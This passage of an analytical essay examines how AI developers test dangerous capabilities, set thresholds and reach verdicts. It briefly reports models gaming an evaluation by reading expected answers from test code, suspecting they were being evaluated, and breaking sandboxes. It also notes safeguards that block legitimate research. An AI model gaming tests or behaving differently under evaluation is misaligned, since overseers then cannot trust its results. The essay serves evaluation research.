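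The threat model determines which figure applies. If a program crashes on the attacker's own computer, the attacker loses only the time needed to fix it. If a break-in fails and sets off an alarm, the attacker may lose everything gained so far, and the defenders may make the next attempt harder. A person working with the model can also save its progress, even if the model could not do so alone.

### What a record of failures can rule out

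Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much retained progress changes the conclusion when a model has failed every stage test. They consider a task with k milestones and a model that makes B attempts, each at one milestone, and assume that every attempt has the same small chance p of success.

If a failure erases all progress, the model needs k successes in a row. Such a streak could end at about B different points, and the probability of a streak ending at any given one is p^k, so the chance of completing the task is about Bp^k.

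If the model keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, so the chance of completing the task is about (Bp)^k/k!.

With four milestones, a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second gives about 1 in 240,000. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first figure but multiplies the second by 16. Both formulas are approximations for rare successes. The second also requires Bp to be small, so it would not work for the running example.

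Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to a real all-zero record. Phuong and colleagues had tested two early Gemini models on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", and both models failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. How many attempts could such a model make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%? At 97.5% confidence, the answers are:

| After a failure, the model | Attempts with at most 1% risk |
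|---|---|
| Starts again from the beginning | 185 |
| Keeps all its progress | 10 |

The first figure comes from a computer-assisted proof, and a simpler formula gives 169.

Considering all 40 failures together gives a much lower limit on whole-task success than considering each stage separately. Ten failures at one stage are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and four rates of 31% would give a whole-task rate of almost 1% on a single try. But a model with a 31% success rate at every stage would almost never fail all 40 runs. If the evaluator considers the 40 failures together, the highest plausible whole-task rate is about 1 in 16,600, which comes from equal stage rates of about 8.8%.

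When a model can make many attempts, the testing required can become impractical. If every failure erases all progress, an evaluator needs about 1,200 runs with no successes to show that a model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator needs about 16 million such runs.

Many real tasks lie between these extremes, because some milestones save progress and others don't. Suppose an agent must pass three milestones in a row without failing before its progress is saved, and then pass a fourth. If each attempt at a milestone succeeds 1% of the time, the fourth takes about 100 attempts, while the first three together take about a million. An agent with 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through the first three, but would almost certainly pass the fourth if it got there.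 The evaluator would therefore learn little about the overall risk from runs at the fourth milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, for such rare risks, the most efficient test divides nearly all its runs equally among the milestones in the difficult stretch.

All these guarantees depend on the untested transport assumption that prepared states are at least as easy for the model as real ones. This assumption must hold after every possible history, so it fails if the model learns from its failed attempts or finds helpful notes from an earlier attempt. The guarantees also require that the model has no other route and cannot skip a milestone. This requirement may not hold, since Højmark's agents skipped or missed milestones in some runs and still got the right answer. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present the figures of 185 and 10 as a conditional calculation and do not claim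 that either Gemini model was safe.

### When stages depend on each other

An estimate can also be wrong because one hidden factor affects several stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two stages, where the factor is present with probability r and the model passes a stage exactly when the factor is present. An evaluator who tests each stage separately, from a fresh start, finds a success rate of r for each and multiplies them to get r². But in a real run the factor is either present for both stages or absent for both, so the model passes both with probability r. If r is 10%, the estimate is 1% and the true rate is 10%.

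A model's refusals could make multiplied stage scores underestimate whole-task success. Suppose a model refuses a task half the time, sticks to that decision for the whole run, and otherwise completes all four stages without difficulty. It would pass each stage 50% of the time in separate tests, and multiplying those scores gives an estimate of about 6%, but it would complete half of all full runs. Here a shared cause makes the stages succeed together more often than multiplication predicts, whereas common-cause failure in the reactor pumps makes them fail together more often.

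Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates both errors with a coin toss that decides two steps. The agent completes both steps half the time if both succeed on heads, but never if one requires heads and the other tails. Each step succeeds half the time in either case, so multiplying their success rates gives one quarter. Similarly, an attacker who breaks into a network noisily could set off an alarm that blocks the next stage.

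If a task requires passing all four stages, and their separate success rates are 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, the whole-task success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It can't be higher than 10% because every successful run must pass the stage with the 10% success rate. To narrow this range, the evaluator has to know how success at one stage relates to success at the others.

Conditional rates solve the problem if the prepared states preserve the hidden factor. Suppose some companies in a simulated test have careless security throughout. If the evaluator starts stage B from the model's own successful runs of stage A, most of those runs will be at careless companies, as they would be in a real attack. Building a new company for each stage removes this link between success at stage A and careless security at stage B.

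Hidden factors also affect how much repeated attempts help. A 3.6% success rate could mean that the model has a 3.6% chance against every target, or that it always succeeds against 36 targets in 1,000 and never against the rest. If an attacker picks one target at random and tries it 50 times, the chance of success is 84% in the first case but 3.6% in the second. In both cases, an attacker who tries 50 different targets once each has an 84% chance of getting into at least one. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by running the model several times against each target and checking whether the results for each target agree.

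### Small gains over long chains

When a task has many steps, a small improvement at each one can have a large effect on the whole. If a model must complete n steps, each with an independent success rate of p and no chance to correct a mistake, it completes them all with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which whole-task success falls to a chosen rate s:

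number of steps ≈ ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. A further rise to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point per step but makes the achievable chain ten times as long. Højmark and colleagues point out that this can make a capability seem to appear suddenly. A developer who tracks only complete successes may see almost none in one model and frequent ones in the next, even though the success rate per step rose gradually.

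### Whether failure rates stay constant

The table assumes the same chance of failure at every step, however long the run has lasted. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar assumption fitted METR's data on software tasks well. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need, its success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

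In February 2026, Ord abandoned this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. For every model, the best fit was a falling rate. If that is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of this kind can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 63% of 10-minute tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on every task, it would complete 39% of 20-minute tasks (0.63 × 0.63), but with the mixture it completes 47%. The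 agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, although its failure rate never changes during any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in two separate runs of a ten-minute task as in one run of a 20-minute task, since both require 20 minutes without a failure. In the example, the chance is 47% for both. Success in the single long run would be more likely than success in both short runs if the failure rate fell during a task, and less likely if it rose.

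Zhao made this comparison with METR's public records of individual runs. No model showed a falling failure rate at 95% confidence. The results suggested a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five leading models with enough suitable runs in the newer one. When Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of ten models showed a clear rise.

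Even a clear rise could occur either because mistakes accumulate during a task or because tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for AI. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because no task appears at more than one length. The comparison also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length.

Sinha and colleagues used a controlled task to give more direct evidence that mistakes can lead to further mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, yet even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% whole-task success within 15 steps. If its success rate per step had been constant, it would have been about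 95%, which is lower than its accuracy on the first step, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the models could see. Even with a perfect record, the models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone has some effect. Their accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the record. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were not affected by earlier errors. Many current agents use such models, so they may avoid this problem.

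An agent that notices its own errors can also do better than p^n. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that sometimes makes a mistake and then either recovers or fails. In this model, success over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects its mistakes and recovers. The paper also cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It suggests that runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

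Developers can also change how errors build up by organizing the work differently. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers gave models the steps of a disk-moving puzzle separately instead of in one long run. The error rate per step stayed nearly the same as added disks made the puzzle longer. A system with 99.99% success per step would have practically no chance of getting through a million steps without error correction, so one that gets through them must be correcting errors along the way. Even if an evaluator calculates a low p^n for an agent that works in one long run, a developer may be able to complete the task with the same model by dividing the work and checking each step.

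## Setting thresholds for stages and reaching a verdict

Before a developer can act on a success rate, someone has to decide how high is too high. If the results cover several stages, someone also has to decide how to combine them into one verdict. The verdict is "crossed" if the model has reached the capability threshold and "not crossed" otherwise.

### Choosing the threshold for a stage

One way to set a threshold is to compare the model with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, does this for four tests of biological troubleshooting. In one of them, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31%, treated it as the 80th-percentile score, and made it the threshold, which Astra passed with 56%.

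Only 12 experts took another of the tests, so the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores. A different group of 12 could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

Expert scores also don't match the threat model very well. OpenAI uses these tests to judge whether a model could help novices cause known kinds of severe harm. A model that gives worse advice than most experts might still greatly help a novice who has no expert to ask. And good advice may achieve little if the novice can't carry it out, as the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models suggested.

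Some skills have no useful human score to compare against, so developers ask experts where to set the threshold. In one of OpenAI's harder tests, a model must predict how small changes to a protein affect its function. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and described the choice as difficult and preliminary. Experts can judge that 0.60 would be impressive, but they would find it much harder to say at what score a new weapon becomes feasible.

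A developer could instead start from the risk it is willing to accept and work backward. In the invented task with stages A to D, the model's success rates are 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. Suppose an attacker can make ten independent attempts at the whole task, and the developer accepts at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. Each attempt can have a success rate of at most about 0.1%. Since the model gets through A, B and C in 36% of attempts, its success rate at D must be below 0.1% / 0.36, or about 0.28%. To show this with 97.5% confidence, an evaluator would need about 1,300 runs at D with no successes.

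This calculation ties the threshold to the harm, which a comparison with experts does not. But someone has to justify the assumptions of ten attempts and 1%, and the result changes a lot if either is wrong.

### Joining the stage results

Now suppose the evaluator sets the same 50% threshold for every stage. Whether the model crosses depends on the rule for joining the results:

| Rule for "crossed" | Result | Verdict |
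|---|---|---|
| Every stage reaches 50% | D is at 10% | Not crossed |
| Every stage in some sufficient set reaches 50% | A, B and C do, which is enough if a person can do D | Crossed |
| The average reaches 50% | The average is 57.5% | Crossed |
| At least three stages reach 50% | A, B and C do | Crossed |

Averaging the success rates across stages has the same flaw as the readiness score for the drone with the disconnected camera, because easy stages make up for a hard one. Success rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 0% average 75%, but a model that truly can't do stage D will never finish the task alone.

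Counting passed tests makes more sense when the tests are separate signs of one ability. A model that does well on three of four troubleshooting tests is probably good at troubleshooting. Steps in a sequence are not interchangeable, so a model that can do only three of the four may be unable to complete the sequence.

Requiring a model to reach the threshold at every stage makes sense for a task that it must do alone and in order. But a 50% threshold for each stage is a poor guide to success on the whole task. The rule puts the model in the example below the threshold, although that model would probably complete the task at least once in 50 tries. The rule can also rank a less capable model above a more capable one. A model that succeeds half the time at every stage meets the threshold, but it completes the whole task only about 6% of the time if the stage rates can be multiplied. A model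 that always succeeds at A, B and C but succeeds at D 49% of the time misses the threshold, even though it completes the task in 49% of its attempts.

Measurement error makes this rule even more lenient. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% at all four stages, so it should cross the threshold. If the evaluator runs each stage ten times, the model has an 83% chance of getting at least five successes at any one stage, but only a 48% chance of doing so at all four, so the evaluator would clear it more often than not. A cautious evaluator can compare the threshold with the upper bound on each success rate instead of the measured rate. Two successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate of 50%.

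Under the rule about sufficient sets that Irregular uses, the evaluator must state who does which part. If the attacker has a colleague who can do D, the verdict changes without any new test of the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar idea. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each capability threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need.

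### OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development.

OpenAI publishes a numerical threshold for each biology test. The scores in parentheses count every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses may know the answer.

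| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra's score | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 56% (63%) | Yes |
| Errors in published protocols | High | 54% | 41% (45%) | No |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63% (90%) | Yes |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36% | 48% (63%) | Yes |
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 | No |
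| Effects of changes to a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Entry of viruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 | No |

The eight tests cover separate skills, and none covers a whole pathway to a weapon. Astra reached the threshold on three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated it as High, which it called a precaution. If OpenAI counted refusals as failures, Astra's score for hands-on knowledge would fall below the threshold, and the model would reach the threshold on only two of the four tests.

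Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four Critical tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need Critical safeguards for biology. All four tests concern biological design, but OpenAI also lists creative ideation as a bottleneck. Results from longer tasks gave some evidence against this conclusion. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested that could produce viable protein designs within the limits of its design task.

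OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on cyberattacks, using a different kind of evidence. A model is Critical in this area if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In August, after preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. It strengthened its safeguards over the following weeks and confirmed the verdict in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1.

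The tests of separate skills gave high scores that were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

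OpenAI's experts also gave Astra complete tasks, supplying a goal, the target software and standard tools. They supervised only to ensure safety and check the results. Astra took 29 hours to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a web browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found and exploited flaws in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

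These were complete tasks by the standard of the first condition, though neither was an attack on a whole organization. Irregular's test results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had required all the test results to agree, it would have cleared the model. OpenAI published no numerical cutoff for this decision, and its definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

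### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 decisions

Anthropic defines its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons.

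Anthropic has repeatedly judged its strongest models to be past CB-1 but short of CB-2, with varying confidence. In June 2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave the same verdict for Claude Opus 5 in July. It held its September judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

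The evidence for CB-2 includes automated tests of separate design skills, such as predicting how well a virus used in gene therapy packages its DNA. It also includes exercises closer to a whole task, in which people work with the model on a longer problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from two such exercises with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. For one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports unaided, up from 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5.

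The same graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, and again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

The threshold is defined in words, so rewording it can move it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, compares two versions from the first half of 2026 in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The later one requires that a model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it also said that Mythos 5 could give significant help to well-resourced attackers,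 which sounds closer to the earlier wording.

### Warning thresholds

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model might reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment.

The gap between the two thresholds should therefore depend on how quickly models improve and how often evaluators test them. Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% success rate at stage D, and the rate has risen by at most 20 percentage points between assessments. The warning threshold should be no higher than 30%. The model in the running example, at 10%, would be below it. If the next model gains 45 points, it will pass both thresholds at once and the developer will get no warning.

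Google DeepMind does not give numbers for the alert thresholds in its framework. The company can base them on test results, expert assessments and other information, so the framework does not require a particular mix of stage tests and whole-task tests. The tests that Rodriguez and colleagues published for the company mostly covered separate phases of an attack. According to ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the capability threshold above it.

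The company may also adjust an alert threshold, or test more often, if progress speeds up. If a model reaches the threshold but still seems far from the dangerous level, the company may reset the threshold to keep the safety buffer appropriate. That is reasonable when the original threshold was a poor guess, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or moving the threshold for its own convenience. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

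In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which mark the point where a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm and carry their own, lighter requirements. A model reaches one of the company's thresholds for AI research when it has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The company doesn't have to infer this from stage scores, but it can confirm it only after the acceleration has begun.

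Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory relied largely on tests of separate skills and on simulated scenarios, and reported its overall verdicts as zones rather than scores. In 2025 it found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

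### The inability argument

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model below all its thresholds because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability argument. Applied to the running example, it would go:

1. The harm requires stage D.
2. The model can't do D, even for someone who tries hard to elicit it.
3. Nobody working with the model can do D either.
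4. Therefore, the model can't bring about the harm.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion, even though the model succeeds at A, B and C. This argument is very useful in biology because a developer can make it without running the whole task.

The second premise is hard to establish by testing. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more. But an inability argument needs an upper bound. Google DeepMind likewise warns that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, and says its tests must therefore be conservative.

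Developers sometimes strengthen the argument that a model lacks a dangerous skill by testing something easier. OpenAI points out that its protein test is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate that the model can't do the harder task. But models can fail an easy test for reasons unrelated to the skill. On an older protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored 0% while the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%, which probably doesn't mean that Astra was worse at biology.

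The two verdicts also require different amounts of evidence. One missing stage is enough to support "not crossed", but if the threshold describes the whole harm, "crossed" requires evidence of nearly all of it. This is partly logical, since a chain fails if any stage fails. It becomes a bias toward "not crossed" when nobody can test the whole chain and every stage test is uncertain, because each added stage is another point where a test may wrongly suggest that the model lacks a capability, as in the example of the model with a true success rate of 60% at every stage.

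OpenAI's two Critical decisions on Astra fit this pattern. Experts could let the model attack a browser in a laboratory, and OpenAI concluded that it had crossed the cyber threshold. They could not let it develop a new pathogen, so OpenAI relied on four proxies for the biological threshold and concluded that Astra had not crossed it. The verdicts may differ because Astra is better at hacking than at biology. Still, it is hard to see what evidence could have led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had crossed the biological threshold before something close to the harm itself occurred.

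A developer can reverse the burden of proof by acting when it can't rule the capability out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, before it had confirmed the cyber verdict. Google DeepMind has written the same burden into a threshold for models that might evade human oversight. A model reaches this threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Under such a rule, uncertain test results are a reason for caution, so a developer will restrict some harmless models because its tests are poor.

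### Warning levels tied to bottlenecks

A June 2026 proposal, written in response to the Mythos 5 decision, would address the asymmetry without lowering the final threshold. Developers would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them, each tied to a bottleneck. A model would trigger a warning if it made that level's bottleneck easier to overcome, even if nobody had shown that it could help with the whole task.

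The triggers would be based on things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often a person has to correct it. Knowledge and practical execution might have separate levels. The developer would commit to the triggers and the responses before seeing any results. After a trigger, the burden of proof would shift from whoever wants to add safeguards to the developer, who would have to justify not adding them.

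The exercises with Mythos 5.2 show roughly how this might work. Suppose Anthropic had committed in advance to issuing a warning when a model saved ten working days. Mythos 5.2, which saved 15 days, would have triggered it, but Opus 5.5, which saved 8.4, would not. A second warning, for any report that scored 5 out of 10 on feasibility, would not have been triggered. An outsider would then know that the model had made the work faster but had not yet led to workable plans. The thresholds of ten and five are invented, and the proposal doesn't set any. Choosing them would be at least as hard as choosing OpenAI's thresholds.

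Each additional warning level adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer has six, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm for a given model, the chance of at least one is 47%. Anthropic released at least six models between late May and mid-November 2026, so at that rate it could expect false alarms for about three models. Requiring two warnings before acting would reduce the chance of acting on false alarms to about 11% per model, but the developer might then ignore a model that had removed one important bottleneck.

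False alarms can keep users from doing legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, block most biology research tasks. Anthropic has been trying to reduce such blocks, and they fell by about 40% from the previous version. A warning level would disrupt users less if crossing it first led to more testing or closer monitoring, and to broad restrictions only if the concern were confirmed.

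When a test result above a threshold triggers expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to keep the result low. It could choose less skilled participants for a trial, give the model less time, or redefine the bottleneck. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because there are many defensible ways to run a test and people tend to stop looking when they get the answer they hoped for. Publishing the threshold in advance helps only if the developer also commits to the test conditions. If an outside evaluator chose some of the tasks, the developer would find them harder to anticipate.

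Models can also distort test results. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of Astra had worked out how many correct answers to expect in the older protein test from the name of a variable in the test software. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

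The strongest alternative to fixed triggers is an overall judgment that weighs all the evidence together. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall risk. Evaluators can then account for problems that a formula written months earlier can't, such as a contaminated test or a new kind of failure. Judgment can also lead to a stricter verdict, as it did when OpenAI gave more weight to two successful laboratory attacks than to Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets.

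If each model is only modestly better than the last, a developer relying on judgment can reasonably say every time that nothing fundamental has changed, so it is never forced to make a decision. thezvi doubts that Anthropic's method would catch in advance the model that finally makes the difference. A warning level would at least oblige the developer to stop and explain itself at a point it chose earlier. The level doesn't have to be exactly right for that purpose, and the final verdict can still depend on judgment.

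### When most tests reach the maximum

As models improve, they fail fewer stages. Suppose a new model in the running example succeeds every time at A, B and C, but still only 10% of the time at D. Under the rule that every stage must reach 50%, the verdict is still "not crossed", even though the whole-task success rate has risen from 3.6% to 10%. The case for safety now depends entirely on D, so a mistake in how the evaluator built or scored that one test could undermine it.

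OpenAI's biological tests are approaching this situation. Astra reached the threshold on three of the four High tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between strong models. It is considering retiring both, which would change Astra's result from three of four to one of two without any change in the model.

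In Irregular's tests of separate cybersecurity skills, Astra's average success rates were 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion. Only the evasion result could support an argument that the model cannot carry out an undetected attack, and that argument would fail for a target with poor monitoring.

Different companies may also rely on the same few remaining tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the packaging of a gene-therapy virus as a proxy for dangerous design skills. On OpenAI's version, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. Scores might not have improved because the skill is hard for language models, or because the setup holds them back. If it is the setup, or if the proxy has little to do with real weapons, both companies' verdicts could be wrong for the same reason.

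Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one, as OpenAI did with two of its older cyber tests. The harder test can measure some further improvement, but it interrupts the record of progress over time and needs a new threshold, often before anyone knows what score would be worrying.

Developers can also decide that a high score on a saturated test is inconclusive. In a test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but if a low score counts as evidence that a model is safe and a high score counts as inconclusive, the test can only support the verdict that the model is safe. To avoid this, a developer would have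 to decide before the test what it will do if the model gets the maximum score.

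## Risks that appear only when parts are combined

An inability argument depends on the model lacking some part, such as stage D in the running example. In use, the model may have tools that the evaluator never installed, exchange messages with other agents, or work for a person who already has what it lacks. Any of these can supply the missing part, so tests of the separate parts may all look reassuring even when the combination is dangerous.

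| What combines | Example | What separate tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Stages carried out by one agent | An agent breaks into a network, then tries to keep its access | Whatever one stage leaves behind for the next |
| A model and its tools | An agent has one add-on that finds files and another that changes them | What the agent does with one tool's output in another |
| Several agents | Agents tell each other what they have found | Shared information and division of labor |
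| A model and a person | A trained chemist asks for advice | The person's skills, equipment and money |

When the stages are combined within one agent, much of the problem is that their outcomes are statistically dependent, which makes multiplied stage scores unreliable. In the other three cases, the missing part may come from something the evaluator did not test or even think of.

### What a person already has

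In the ladder picture from CSIS, a person and a model each supply some of the rungs. An invented example about forging a painting shows why the same model can matter for one person and not for another:

| Requirement | Model supplies it | Beginner has it | Trained painter has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the artist's habits | Yes | No | No |
| Convincing sales records | Yes | No | No |
| Skill with a brush | No | No | Yes |
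| Old canvas and paint | No | Yes | Yes |

Together, the model and the painter meet all four requirements for a convincing forgery, though neither could produce one alone. A beginner who uses the model still can't paint. A test of the model's knowledge of art would give the same score whether the painter or the beginner was using it.

CSIS wants evaluators to report more than the model's score. They should state the harm, the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model eases, and what human work and physical constraints remain. CSIS also recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without the model.

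A biology experiment from August 2026 shows how much the user's own resources can matter. Researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% is useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, but almost useless to someone who can't test any. CSIS concludes that such models may strengthen a well-resourced laboratory long before they enable a novice.

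Counting the stages an attacker can't yet complete can mislead an evaluator, because some stages are much harder to complete than others. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium, so a person who has learned all the theory is still very far from a weapon. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may know less of the theory and still be much closer. Evaluators also rarely know what real attackers already have, so they must make assumptions about it in the threat model. If they assume too little, the AI model will look safer than it is.

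### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

The preprint *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) puts the problem in mathematical form. It describes an AI system by the capabilities it has and a list of rules for gaining more. Under each rule, a system that has every capability in a given set also gains another one.

A system that starts with a set of capabilities A can gain more by applying every rule whose requirements it meets, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. The final set, called the closure and written cl(A), contains everything the system can reach. A system is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

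Spera proves that two safe systems can be unsafe when combined. The proof uses only two ordinary capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f.

| System | Starts with | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | u₁ | u₁ | Yes |
| Agent B | u₂ | u₂ | Yes |
| A and B together | u₁, u₂ | u₁, u₂, f | No |

Similarly, if a bank vault has two locks and two clerks hold one key each, they can open it only together.

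For two agents to reach a capability together that neither could reach alone, some rule must require more than one capability, like an AND node in an attack tree. If every rule required only one, each capability the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that started with it could have reached the same result alone.

A single example is enough to prove that safe systems do not always combine safely. An obvious objection is that this one is tiny and does little more than restate what "and" means. Spera replies that its small size is a strength, because it shows that the failure doesn't require an elaborate system. The theorem doesn't establish how often such failures happen, or whether any particular pair of agents is dangerous. Spera acknowledges that the idea is not new, since security specialists have studied for decades how combined permissions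 can give someone more access than intended.

The paper's claim that better component design can't fix the failure is too strong. In the example, a developer could refuse to give any agent u₁, and then no combination of agents would reach f. The bank could likewise destroy one of the keys. But withholding u₁ means giving up something that is harmless alone and may be useful, and the developer has to know the rule to see why u₁ matters.

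A more serious limitation is that the method takes the rules as given. A computer can quickly check any pair of agents if the list of rules is complete. If the rule for f is missing, the same calculation wrongly classifies A and B as safe together. An evaluator who leaves out a route to copying a company's files makes the same kind of error.

Spera also looked for rules of this kind in 900 records of agents doing ordinary tasks with several tools. About 43% of the records included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. An automatic procedure identified these steps in one of the two datasets, and checks on two further datasets were still pending. Such rules therefore appear to be common in agents' everyday work, but the figure does not measure how many of them lead to harm.

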